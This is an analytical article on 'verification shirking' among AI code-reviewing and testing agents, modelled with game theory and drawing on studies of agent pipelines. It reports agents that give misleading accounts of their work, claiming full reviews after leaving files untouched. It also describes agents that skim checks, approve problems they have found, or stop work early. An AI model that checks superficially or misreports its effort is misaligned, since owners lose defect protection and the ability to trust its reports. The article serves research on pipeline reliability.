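# Verification shirking between reviewing and testing agents: when each relies on the other to catch defects

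## How reviewing and testing agents share the work of catching defects

Verification shirking is the habit of checking work less carefully because someone else will check it too. Scott Sagan, in *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, asked why extra guards at nuclear sites might make them less secure, and hospitals have long argued over whether a second nurse catches wrong doses or merely reassures the first. The question now applies to software too, because companies use AI agents to both write and check code. These agents are programs in which a language model works in a loop, reading files, running commands and choosing its next step from the results. When two agents check the same code, each may rely on the other, and together they can then miss more faults than one agent with sole responsibility would.

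### One agent writes, two agents check

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers combine two discount codes. A writing agent edits the pricing code and submits the edit as a change, also called a pull request. A reviewing agent reads the change and approves it or objects. A testing agent writes tests, runs them against the change and reports pass or fail. If neither finds a problem, the change goes live. The shop is the pipeline owner, which means it deploys both checkers and bears the loss from every escaped defect, a defect that both of them missed.

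Published designs look much like this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a team of architect, coder, tester and reviewer that repeats its work until the result is fit to ship. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, describes ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that similarly assign language models the jobs in a software company. Of the 106 studies covered in *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), 31 gave imitating how people do the job as a reason for their design.

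Reviewing and testing agents notice different defects. A reviewing agent often cannot run anything and must reason from the text of the task and the draft, which *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls static review. Reading is a good way to catch code that does something other than what the owner asked for, or that damages a neighbouring feature. In the shop, a reviewer might notice that the edit also deleted the line that rejects expired codes, which a test of combined discounts would probably miss.

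METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, measured this gap. It asked four maintainers of open-source projects to judge 296 changes written by agents, without running any tests. Even after METR adjusted for how often the same maintainers rejected good human work, they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the original problem. The result is better evidence of what tests miss than of what a reviewing agent would find today, because the reviewers were people and the agents dated from 2024 and 2025.

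A testing agent sees how code behaves when it runs. The tester in *AgentForge* (2026), a pipeline of planner, coder and tester, writes tests for typical use, edge cases and error paths. Two 60% discounts in the shop might produce a negative price, and one test would show it at once, whereas someone reading the code has to think of the case first. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent rewrote an old COBOL program in Python and its own checks passed. A separate critic then tried an arithmetic underflow and found that Python wrote a minus sign where the COBOL field had none, which broke the record format. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found a matching weakness in human reviewers on the Chromium OS project, who were more likely to miss vulnerabilities that show up only when the code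 runs or that require understanding a large stretch of it.

Reviewing and testing can also catch many of the same defects. Reviews find logical faults when a careful reader follows a test case through the code by hand, according to *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017). If the shop's code applies the two discounts in the wrong order, either checker could catch it. Relying on the other checker looks sensible for these shared defects, but a reviewing agent can't easily skip only those. If it skips a file because tests will cover it, it also misses the deleted expiry check, which no other checker would have found.

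### Where the 4% figure comes from

The usual argument for a second checker is arithmetic. If a diligent check by either checker has a chance *p* = 80% of finding a given defect, the first checker catches 800 out of 1,000 defects. The second catches 80% of the remaining 200, which is 160, and 40 escape. The escape rate is (1 − *p*)² = 0.2² = 4%, compared with 20% for one checker alone.

The same reasoning appears in *Independent Double Checks*, guidance for hospitals from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). By its calculation, a double check that catches 95% of errors, the best detection rate in the studies it cites, can cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%.

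An 80% detection rate is plausible for code. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts an early IBM study in which formal inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines, or 82% of all the defects found, and unit tests found 8. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested reviewing agents on bugs from real projects. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the change was merged and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. Both studies count only defects that somebody found, so the share of all existing defects caught may well be lower.

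The 4% rests on two assumptions. The first is that the checkers' misses are independent, so a defect the first checker overlooked is no harder than average for the second to catch. This often fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that copies of one model tend to make the same errors, and ISMP Canada warns that two people can both misread the same badly displayed number. The second assumption is that neither checker changes its effort because the other exists.

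The second assumption should be questioned more than it usually is, because its failure can do more damage. Suppose both checkers work diligently but miss exactly the same defects. Then 20% escape, the same as with one checker, and the money spent on the second is wasted. Now suppose the misses are independent but each checker relaxes until it finds only half the defects. Then 25% escape, which is worse than with one diligent checker. Two equally effective, independent checkers outperform one diligent checker only if each finds more than about 55% of the defects.

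This outcome is possible in theory. *Redundancy and Reliability* models a team whose members monitor the same system, and each added member lowers the effort of all the others. Reliability holds up only if easing off slightly spares members much of the burden, so that nobody eases off far. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guarded site using Sagan's three reasons why redundancy might backfire: errors in common, social shirking, and overcompensation, which means taking bigger risks because the safeguards look strong. The simulation supported two of the three.

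Most work on agent pipelines treats effort as fixed. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a pipeline close to the one described here, with a test that uses few resources but may silently stop working, and a steadier reviewer that uses more. But in this model a controller picks the level of checking, failures are independent given the state of the tools, and the agents do not optimise strategically.

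### Shirking and three things that look like it

Verification shirking means skimming a check because another checker will supposedly catch the defect. A skimmed check takes almost no effort and finds almost nothing. For a language model, the practical question is whether it checks less when its instructions mention a second checker than when they don't. Answering this doesn't require settling whether the model "expects" anything in the human sense.

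Suppose a negative price reaches the live shop after the reviewing agent approved the change. One explanation is shirking. The agent may have opened only one of the five files because a testing agent would run next, when it would have opened all five if there were no testing agent.

The reviewing agent may instead have read everything, noticed the problem, and withdrawn its objection after seeing that the tests had passed. This is deference, in which an agent adopts another checker's verdict over its own finding. Deference requires a visible verdict, so hiding the test result should prevent it, whereas shirking can happen before there is any verdict to see.

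Habituation is a decline in scrutiny with repeated exposure, whether or not another checker exists. After two hundred harmless changes, a reviewer only glances at the next one. An agent that starts each change with no memory of earlier ones can't habituate, so this explanation applies to agents mainly in long sessions or in systems that carry notes from one change to the next.

The agent may also have missed the defect because it was unable to find it. Yang and colleagues found that reviewing agents do worse on bugs that require reasoning across distant parts of a program, and that they sometimes trusted misleading descriptions of the change. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) identifies a level of capability below which adding a reviewer costs money but has no measurable effect. Incentives would not help a reviewer below that level find more defects.

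The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) gives similar reasons for failed double checks in hospitals. These include staff checking out of habit without real appraisal, deferring to authority, and believing that someone else will catch any mistake (diffusion of responsibility). ISMP adds that conditions which caused the first error, such as a confusing label, can easily cause the second.

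These four do not account for every poor check. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a pipeline with a planner, a builder and an evaluator that clicked through the finished application. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but convinced itself they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed edge cases. That resembles shirking, but the evaluator was the only dedicated checker, and nobody compared its effort with and without a partner. Inability does not fully explain the poor checks either, because rewriting the evaluator's instructions over several rounds improved them. Some agents may check lightly by default, so researchers who observe light checking in a pair cannot attribute it to shirking without also observing the same agent working alone.

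### What effort means for a language model

A language model has no wages or free time, so its effort has to be measured by things that can be counted. The usual measures are tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and by which providers charge), tool calls, files opened and tests run. A diligent check uses as many of these as the change requires, which costs money, takes time and fills part of the model's limited working memory.

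Agents differ a lot by these measures. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, half of Claude Opus 5's runs had ended by turn 35, and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's by turn 17. Neither ran code often. Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.7% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that coding agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their edits with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

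More effort can help agents detect more defects, but the cost of the improvement varies widely. Yang and colleagues raised one model's detection rate from 36% to 57% by increasing its reasoning effort, at 23 times the cost. Instructions that encouraged an agent to explore the code improved detection by up to 5.8% for about 10% more. An agent's effort can therefore change enough to matter without a large change in spending.

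Token use alone is a poor measure of how carefully an agent reviews code. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), agents used more tokens on code with a low maintainability score without leaving more comments, and file size accounted for the association. An agent paging through a long file uses many tokens whether or not it examines the code closely. The files an agent opens are a better measure, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models sets of files to review, small enough to fit in each model's working memory, and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a full review or not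 mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

That setup had no second checker to rely on, so this isn't evidence of shirking. It does show that an owner who reads only the final report cannot tell a diligent check from a partial one.

### Whether agents with one owner can shirk

In economics, moral hazard arises when effort is burdensome and hidden and mostly benefits others. The checker does the work of a careful check, but the owner gets most of the benefit and can't see whether the check was careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this idea to human reviewers, arguing that when the consequences of a miss feel remote, shallow review becomes the rational choice even for people who mean to be careful.

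An obvious objection is that none of this applies to software agents. The shop runs both checkers, which may be copies of one model. Neither benefits from saving tokens, so they have no separate interests to pursue.

But agents can shirk without having separate interests in the human sense. If a developer trains the reviewing agent with a reward that subtracts its token use and adds a bonus whenever the pipeline as a whole catches the defect, training favours a reviewer that skims whenever the tester is likely to succeed. A budget can have a similar effect without further training. Anthropic's engineer reports that some models wrapped up work early as they neared what they took to be their memory limit; the effect was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largely gone in Opus 4.5. Those models were responding only to a perceived budget, with no partner involved. A developer adds a partner to that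 budget pressure by writing in the reviewer's prompt that tokens are scarce and a tester comes next.

Language models can also learn shirking as a habit from human writing, which includes plenty of reviewers who approve changes because the tests passed. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) starts from social loafing, the finding that people try less hard in larger groups, and looks for a counterpart in language models. However, it frames the effect as vulnerability to peer pressure, which is closer to deference than to shirking.

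Each route could produce the behaviour, but whether any of them does is an empirical question. The objection also still has some merit. Once someone has noticed shirking, it may be easier to remove among agents than among employees, because a shop can rewrite its agents' prompts and a developer can change their rewards, while a shop cannot rewrite its employees' motives.

### Substitutes, complements and equilibrium

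How much one checker gains by relaxing depends on how the two efforts combine. They are substitutes when one checker's diligence lowers the value of the other's. For example, when one of the 80% checkers works alone, its diligence raises the share of defects caught from 0% to 80%. Beside a diligent partner, the same work raises the share from 80% to 96%, a fifth of the gain it makes alone.

The two agents' efforts are complements when more effort by one raises the value of effort by the other. For example, if the reviewing agent marks the functions it finds suspicious and the testing agent aims its tests at them, careful review makes testing more productive. Each agent then has more reason to work when the other does.

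An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. It may still be bad for the owner. If the reviewing agent checks diligently, the testing agent skims, and neither would do better by switching alone, the equilibrium is pure because each agent sticks to a single choice. In a mixed equilibrium, the agents choose at random with fixed probabilities. For example, if each agent independently checks diligently on 70% of changes, both skim on 9% of all changes.

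## The game between two checkers

Suppose one in five changes to the shop's code contains a defect (*d* = 0.2), and a diligent check finds it 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8). A diligent check costs one unit (*c* = 1). An escaped defect costs the shop 50 units (*D* = 50), and each checker bears 10 of those (*L* = 10). For an employee, *L* might be blame or a smaller bonus. For an agent, it could be what the developer deducts from its reward in training.

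In this game, a skimmed check takes no effort and finds no defects, and the checkers miss defects independently of each other. The game is simultaneous, so each checker chooses how hard to work without seeing the other's choice.

### Payoffs and equilibria

A checker's payoff is the negative of its average loss per change. The loss is what it loses by checking, if it checks, plus its penalty multiplied by the chance that a defect is present and escapes. If the reviewing agent checks and the testing agent skims, the reviewing agent loses 1 by checking. It also misses a defect in one change in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which adds an average loss of 0.4, so its payoff is −1.4. The testing agent has only the 0.4 loss, so its payoff is −0.4.

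| This checker | Other checker checks | Other checker skims |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | −1 − 0.2 × 0.04 × 10 = −1.08 | −1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = −1.4 |
| Skims | −0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 | −0.2 × 10 = −2 |

If the testing agent skims, the reviewing agent does better by checking (−1.4) than by skimming (−2). If the testing agent checks, the reviewing agent does better by skimming (−0.4) than by checking (−1.08). The testing agent faces the same payoffs, so the game has two pure equilibria. In each, one agent checks and the other skims, and 20% of defects escape, the same share as with a single checker.

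The shop would be better off if both checked. Including the checks and the full loss of 50 per escaped defect, each change costs the shop 2.4 on average with two diligent checkers, 3 with one and 10 with none. The second check costs 1 and saves the shop 1.6 in losses from escaped defects. But it saves the checker who makes it only 0.32 in penalties, which is less than the check costs, so the checker skims.

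The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let *q* be the probability that the testing agent checks. A defect then gets past it with probability 1 − *pq*, so by checking, the reviewing agent avoids an expected penalty of *dpL*(1 − *pq*), or 1.6 × (1 − 0.8*q*). The reviewing agent should always check if this is more than 1 and always skim if it is less. It is indifferent only when the expected penalty equals 1, which happens at *q* = 0.47. The same calculation gives the reviewing agent's probability of checking.

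Each checker then misses 62.5% of defects, and 0.625² = 39% escape both. Most of these escapes come from the 28% of changes that both happen to skim. In 1,000 changes with 200 defects, 78 escape, compared with 40 when only one checker works diligently and 8 when both do. The checkers are also worse off, with a payoff of −1.25 each instead of the −1.08 they would get if both always checked, but either one could then gain by skimming.

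### How the penalty decides the outcome

When the other agent skims, a check reduces expected penalties by *dpL*, which exceeds its cost *c* only if *L* is above *c*/(*dp*) = 6.25. Below this level, neither agent checks, whatever the other does. When the other agent checks, it catches 80% of the defects, so a second check reduces expected penalties by only *dp*(1 − *p*)*L*. This exceeds *c* if *L* is above *c*/(*dp*(1 − *p*)) = 31.25, and above that level both agents check. Between the two levels, either one agent checks and the other skims, or both randomise between checking and skimming.

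| Penalty *L* | Pure equilibrium | Defects escaping | Mixed equilibrium: each checks | Defects escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | neither checks | 100% | none | n/a |
| 10 | one checks | 20% | 47% of the time | 39% |
| 14 | one checks | 20% | 69% | 20% |
| 20 | one checks | 20% | 86% | 10% |
| 30 | one checks | 20% | 99% | 4% |
| 40 | both check | 4% | none | n/a |

Two randomising checkers let through more defects than one responsible checker only when the penalty is below about 14. With a penalty of 20, they let through half as many. In the pure equilibrium, raising the penalty from 7 to 31 has no effect.

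The shop cannot get both agents to check simply by dividing its loss between them, because each would have to bear more than 31.25, or more than 62.5 together, and the whole loss is only 50. Bengt Holmström proved a general theorem about this difficulty in teams, which is discussed later with the incentive schemes.

### Adding more checkers

This game closely resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a burdensome job, and everyone loses if nobody does. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) uses it to model diffusion of responsibility. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of commuters who drive past a broken traffic signal. One phone call is enough to report it, but each driver may assume that another has already called.

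*Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, includes a three-player version of this game. In one setting, a volunteer always receives 2.5, while a player who holds back receives 4 if anyone else volunteers and nothing if nobody does. Holding back is therefore better only if someone else volunteers, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma defecting is better whatever the other player does. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, exactly one player volunteers.

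The checkers' game differs from Diekmann's because a diligent check can miss a defect. A checker that misses one still benefits if its partner catches it, so a second check has some value even after the first. Diekmann found that players in his game's mixed equilibrium get no more than they could guarantee themselves by always volunteering. In the checkers' game, the mixed equilibrium gives each checker −1.25, slightly better than the −1.4 it could guarantee by always checking.

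Adding checkers lets more defects escape in the mixed equilibrium. A checker gains nothing by switching only if the chance that all the others miss a given defect is 62.5%, however many others there are. With two checkers, each misses 62.5% of defects, so 0.625² = 39% escape. With three, the other two must both miss 62.5% of defects, so each misses 79%, and 0.79³ = 49% escape. With *n* checkers, the share that escapes is (*c*/(*dpL*)) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

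| Number of checkers | Each checks | Defects escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% of the time | 39% |
| 3 | 26% | 49% |
| 5 | 14% | 56% |
| 10 | 6% | 59% |

The escape rate approaches 62.5% but never passes it. In a pure equilibrium, adding checkers doesn't change the escape rate, because one checks, the rest skim, and 20% of defects escape.

These figures assume that each checker's penalty stays at 10 as the team grows. If the shop instead divides a fixed penalty of 20 among them, three checkers bear 6.67 each, and 91% of defects escape in the mixed equilibrium. Four checkers bear 5 each, which is too little to make even one of them check. Splitting the penalty can therefore do more harm than adding checkers.

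### When effort comes in any amount

The result that more checkers can be worse depends partly on treating a check as all or nothing. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) let each agent choose any amount of effort. In his total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, as the strength of a city wall might depend on all the builders' work. Each agent adds effort until the benefit it gets from a little more no longer justifies the extra effort, so each has a target for the total. An agent does nothing if the others' combined effort already meets its target.

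When the agents are identical, they all have the same target for total effort. Adding agents may divide that effort into smaller shares, but it doesn't change the total. Varian concludes that reliability stays constant as identical agents are added, although it is always below the best level for the group. That best level rises with the number of agents, because each new one also benefits from a reliable system.

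The checkers' game can also be modeled with divisible checks. Suppose one full check misses 20% of defects, two miss 4%, and half a check misses about 45% (the square root of 0.2). With the same costs and penalties, the agents stop when their combined effort reaches 0.73 of a full check, and 31% of defects escape, whether there are one, two or ten checkers. The shop would want 1.73 checks, which would let 6% escape.

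The mixed equilibrium does worse because each agent decides whether to check without knowing what the others will do. Under Varian's assumptions, no agent in equilibrium would want to check more after seeing how much the others had checked. When agents randomise, they sometimes all skip a check that one of them would have done had it known the others would skip it, and this happens more often with more agents.

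If the agents differ, the one with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work and the rest do none. Varian points out that this can be the wrong agent. If the reviewing agent bears a much larger penalty than the testing agent, it will do all the checking even when the testing agent could do it more cheaply. (All this is for simultaneous choices; he finds that reliability can fall further when one agent moves first.)

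The calculation above, in which adding checkers leaves reliability unchanged, is a boundary case. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, whether extra checkers help depends on how the effort needed to halve a checker's miss rate changes as the rate falls. Reliability stays constant if going from 40% missed to 20% takes the same effort as going from 20% to 10%. Adding checkers helps if each further halving takes more effort, and hurts if it takes less.

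The right version of the game for software agents depends on the task. The continuous version fits better when an agent chooses how many files to open. Deciding whether to run a slow test suite is closer to an all-or-nothing choice.

Varian also considers systems that are only as reliable as their least careful agent. In these systems, each agent matches the other's effort up to a point, so their efforts are complements. There are many equilibria, including one in which neither agent makes any effort. This case doesn't apply to two checkers looking for the same defect, because either can catch it.

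### A better author can lead to more escaped defects

The shop might hope to avoid the problem by using a better writing agent. In the mixed equilibrium this can backfire. The number of escaped defects per change is the defect rate multiplied by the share that escapes:

*d* × (*c*/(*dpL*))² = *c*²/(*dp*²*L*²)

Since *d* is now in the denominator, more defects escape as the author improves. Each check is worth less when there are fewer defects to find, and the checkers check less by more than enough to cancel the improvement. This continues until *d* falls to 0.125. Below that, neither agent checks and every defect escapes, so further improvement by the author reduces escapes again.

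| Changes with a defect | Escapes per 100 changes, mixed equilibrium | Escapes per 100 changes, one checks if worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| 13% | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If an author halves its defect rate from 20% to 10%, the number of escaped defects rises from 7.8 to 10 per 100 changes. If the defect rate keeps falling, escapes drop below their original level only once fewer than 7.8% of changes are defective.

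The last column matters more in practice because it doesn't depend on anyone randomising. With one diligent checker, escapes fall steadily as the author improves, until the defect rate drops below 12.5%. Checking then stops being worthwhile for the agent, and escapes jump from about 2.5 to 12.5 per 100 changes. A checker with no partner would stop at the same point, so this jump isn't due to shirking. It happens because the checker's penalty is 10 while the shop loses 50. For the shop, a first check is worthwhile until fewer than 2.5% of changes are defective.

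Raising the penalty as the author improves would prevent the jump. Halving the defect rate doubles the penalty needed to keep one checker working, so at *d* = 0.1 the penalty has to exceed 12.5.

All of this requires the checkers to adjust to the author's record. They could adjust if their prompts describe that record, or if a developer trains them on changes with few defects and a reward that includes a penalty for checking.

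### Which equilibrium would occur

The payoffs alone don't determine whether one checker works while the other skims or both randomise. The best evidence comes from hawk-dove, a game of conflict whose payoffs have the same ranking as the checkers'. Skimming corresponds to playing hawk, the aggressive choice, which gives a high payoff if the other player yields and a low one if both play hawk.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had groups of 10 or 12 students play the game for two minutes at a time. Students could switch choices whenever they liked. In some rounds, each student played against everyone else in the group. In others, the researchers split the group in two and each student played only against the other half. The students did not know which arrangement they were in.

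When everyone played everyone, the share of hawks settled within seconds near two thirds, the value in the mixed equilibrium. When the group was split into halves that played each other, the halves' shares of hawks differed by about 60 percentage points by the end of a round, compared with 23 when everyone played everyone. The halves didn't separate completely, but they moved towards the pure equilibrium even though this left one half much poorer. This also reduced costly clashes, and combined earnings ended at 77% of the maximum, compared with 55% under the mixed pattern.

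Clear roles favour a pure equilibrium because, when reviewing agents only ever meet testing agents, a small difference in how often the two roles check can grow. If testing agents check a little more, reviewing agents gain by checking less, which gives testing agents a reason to check even more. Interchangeable checkers drawn from one pool cannot diverge in this way because they have no roles to distinguish them.

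The starting point influences which role ends up doing the work. Oprea and colleagues randomly assigned the students' first choices in each round. When those choices clearly favoured the pattern in which the previous round had ended, the two halves of the group returned to it about 90% of the time. When the choices clearly favoured the opposite pattern, the halves returned to the earlier one only about half the time. A pipeline that starts with thorough tests and light review could therefore stay that way, even if effort would be better spent on review.

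Differences in cost can have the same effect. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) ran a volunteer's dilemma with 252 students, in which one player could steal from the others and any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. When one victim could do this for 25 and the others for 35, the others almost never acted. The victim with the lower cost acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in groups of five, rising to 84% in the last five of 15 rounds for groups of five. Everyone has to be able to see the difference in cost for this to work, and people in larger groups seemed to need time to respond to it.

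A reviewing agent and a testing agent have different jobs and usually different costs, so a pure equilibrium is the more plausible outcome if their behaviour responds to incentives at all. An expected 20% of defects then escape, which is no worse than with one checker, though the shop may be paying for a second that contributes nothing. The shop can also decide who checks by making one agent responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, reach a similar conclusion by proving that when two agents make a decision, the only way to avoid diffusion of responsibility is for one of them to decide alone. Their proof concerns accountability for an outcome rather than effort.

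Two copies of one model with identical prompts are a harder case. Nothing distinguishes them, so they can't agree in advance which one will check and which will skim. But each could reason that its copy will make the same decision. This is called superrationality, and Diekmann suggested it as a possible way out of the volunteer's dilemma. If both copies use the checking probability that is best when they share it, each checks 86% of the time and only 10% of defects escape. As Diekmann noted of his own game, this is not an equilibrium, because a checker would gain by skimming if it could switch alone. Switching alone may be impossible, though, if the two copies really do decide alike.

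Roles don't guarantee a pure equilibrium either. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) shows that the separation can fail when agents learn from a few past encounters. Suppose nearly all testing agents check and nearly all reviewing agents skim. A testing agent that looks at only two past reviews, one of which happens to be careful, would conclude that half of reviewers are careful. With the payoffs used here, that is enough to make skimming its better choice. If such unrepresentative samples are common enough, they pull both roles back towards mixing.

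The students in the hawk-dove experiment could see everyone's choices at once, which made such accidents unlikely. But the theory also requires payoffs that don't balance the two choices too evenly, and in the checkers' game the balance is nearly even, since each checker skims 53% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. Reviewing and testing agents could therefore end up mixing, but this is not the most likely result.

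### Why mixed equilibria deserve caution

In a mixed equilibrium each checker is indifferent between checking and skimming, so it has no reason to check exactly 47% of the time. The mix can arise without any individual randomising. If about half the agents in a large pool always check and the rest never do, each agent faces the same odds as if its partner had randomised. Oprea and colleagues found that many of their students specialised in this way. The mix can also arise if the effort of checking varies from one change to the next in ways that only the checker can see, so that it checks the short files and skims the long ones.

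A more serious problem is that each checker's probability of checking depends on the *other's* payoff. Suppose the testing agent's cost of checking falls from 1 to 0.8 while the reviewing agent's stays at 1. The testing agent still checks 47% of the time, because that rate keeps the reviewing agent indifferent between checking and not checking. The reviewing agent now checks more often, 62.5% of the time. The agent with the lower cost therefore does less of the checking, which is hard to believe. Diekmann tested this kind of prediction in a 1993 follow-up, *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game*, and his data apparently contradicted it. The pure equilibrium in which the best-placed player volunteers fitted the data better.

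The result about better authors follows from the same logic. When the author improves, checking becomes less valuable, so each checker has to become less reliable to keep the other indifferent between checking and shirking. The direction of this effect is plausible, since people do relax when they expect few errors, but the exact formula deserves little weight.

Experiments also cast doubt on the prediction that larger groups do worse. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that the chance of nobody volunteering fell instead of rising. They explain the fall by adding random noise to their model of people's choices. If everyone occasionally volunteers for no strategic reason, a large group will almost always contain someone who does. *Fact-Finding in Social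 Networks* (2025) describes this result as the usual pattern in the experimental research.

Some experiments don't show individual effort declining as groups grow. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of 3 to about 100 people who played only once, and found that volunteering did not fall steadily with group size. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 2,000 online workers hired to rate comments for hate speech. The researchers then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another batch, which would help them judge the quality of the ratings. If anyone volunteered, the whole team earned a bonus. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in a further experiment, where the researchers told workers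 that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the pay.

Some people also prefer to do a good deed themselves even if someone else would have done it. Bergstrom and colleagues estimate that 15% to 36% of their subjects had this preference, depending on cost and recognition. One checker with this preference is enough to avoid the mixed equilibrium, because its partner then does best by skimming every time. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, shows in theory that if members have some aversion to ambiguity (a dislike of uncertain odds), adding members may make a small group less likely to get the job done, but a large enough group always does it.

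Most of this evidence counts against the mixed equilibrium's predictions for large groups, but a pipeline with one reviewing agent and one testing agent is a pair. The mixed equilibrium predicts behavior more accurately for pairs with equal costs. Przepiorka and Diekmann predicted that each victim in a pair would act 50% of the time and observed 47%. In groups of five, they predicted 16% and observed 24%, and the chance that at least one victim acted was no lower than in pairs. The 39% escape rate for two interchangeable checkers is therefore more credible than the 49% for three.

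## Order of checking, visible effort and shared blind spots

So far the two checkers have chosen at the same time. But in most pipelines, the testing agent starts only after the reviewing agent has approved the change. The numbers in the shop example stay the same.

### Checking in turn

Suppose the reviewing agent goes first, checks diligently and never rejects a sound change. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 are defective and it rejects 160 of those. The testing agent receives the other 840, of which 40 are defective, so the chance of a defect has fallen from 20% to 4.8%. A second diligent check would find 80% of the remaining defects and spare the testing agent a penalty of 10 for each one, an average saving of 0.048 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.38 per change. The effort of checking a change counts as 1 on the same scale, which is more than the saving, so the testing agent skims.

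For the shop, which loses 50 per escaped defect, the same check is worth 1.90, nearly twice what it costs. Checking in sequence also saves the shop some money, because the testing agent skips changes that the reviewing agent has rejected. Two diligent checkers cost the shop 2.24 per change in sequence and 2.4 side by side.

The testing agent may not know whether the reviewing agent was diligent. If it puts the probability of that at *q*, a change that reaches it is defective with probability

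*d*(1 − *pq*) / (1 − *dpq*)

The numerator is the chance that a change is defective and got past the reviewing agent, and the denominator is the chance that any change, defective or not, got past it. A check is worthwhile only if the result is above 12.5%, since 0.125 × 0.8 × 10 = 1, which requires *q* to be below 0.54. The testing agent therefore does better to skip its check even when the reviewing agent is only slightly more likely than not to have done its job.

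People seem less willing to skip checking than this calculation implies. In *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004), people made decisions one after another, and each could first buy a private clue for a small fee. In theory, only the first person buys a clue and everyone else copies. In the laboratory, people bought too many clues, apparently because they could follow only short chains of reasoning about what others knew. Buying a clue is much simpler than checking code, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second checker always stops where the calculation predicts.

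### When the first checker's effort is visible

Suppose the testing agent can see how hard the reviewing agent worked, perhaps from a log of the files it opened. If the reviewing agent checks, the testing agent skims, and the reviewing agent's payoff is −1.4. If the reviewing agent skims, the testing agent sees this and faces a 20% chance of a defect. A check is then worth 1.6 to the testing agent, so it checks, and the reviewing agent's payoff is −0.4. The reviewing agent therefore does better by skimming.

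The escape rate is 20%, the same as with a single checker. Visibility rules out the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game, in which 39% of defects escaped, because the testing agent no longer has to guess whether the reviewing agent did the work. But it also rules out the equilibrium in which the reviewing agent does the work, which the shop may have preferred.

When agents can do any fraction of a check, having them choose their effort in turn can let more defects escape. Varian proved that when reliability depends on total effort, a sequential game is never more reliable than a simultaneous one and may be less so. Suppose an escaped defect means a loss of 10 for the testing agent but only 7 for the reviewing agent. If they choose at the same time, the testing agent does all the checking and 31% of defects escape. If the testing agent goes first, it can do nothing and leave the checking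 to the reviewing agent, which stops sooner because it has less at stake, and 44% escape. The testing agent's average loss still falls from 1.35 to 0.89.

If the reviewing agent goes first instead, it does nothing, the testing agent does the work, and the escape rate stays at 31%. Varian therefore advises putting the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio first, meaning the one that gains less from a reliable system relative to the cost of its effort. According to Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, if the agents could bid for first place, the one that valued reliability least would win, so bidding would produce the order the shop wants. The order stops mattering when the gap between the agents' ratios is wide. If the reviewing agent lost only 4 from an escaped defect, its escape rate when working alone would be 78%, and the testing agent would rather do the work itself even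 when it went first.

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested Varian's model with 192 students. Each had 17 tokens to keep or put into an account that benefited both members of a pair, one more than the other. Pairs contributed 10.2 tokens on average when the member with more to gain went first, compared with 14.3 when both chose at once and 13.3 when the other member went first. Varian's model correctly predicted that contributions would be lower when the member with more to gain went first, but it predicted a much larger drop, to 6 tokens.

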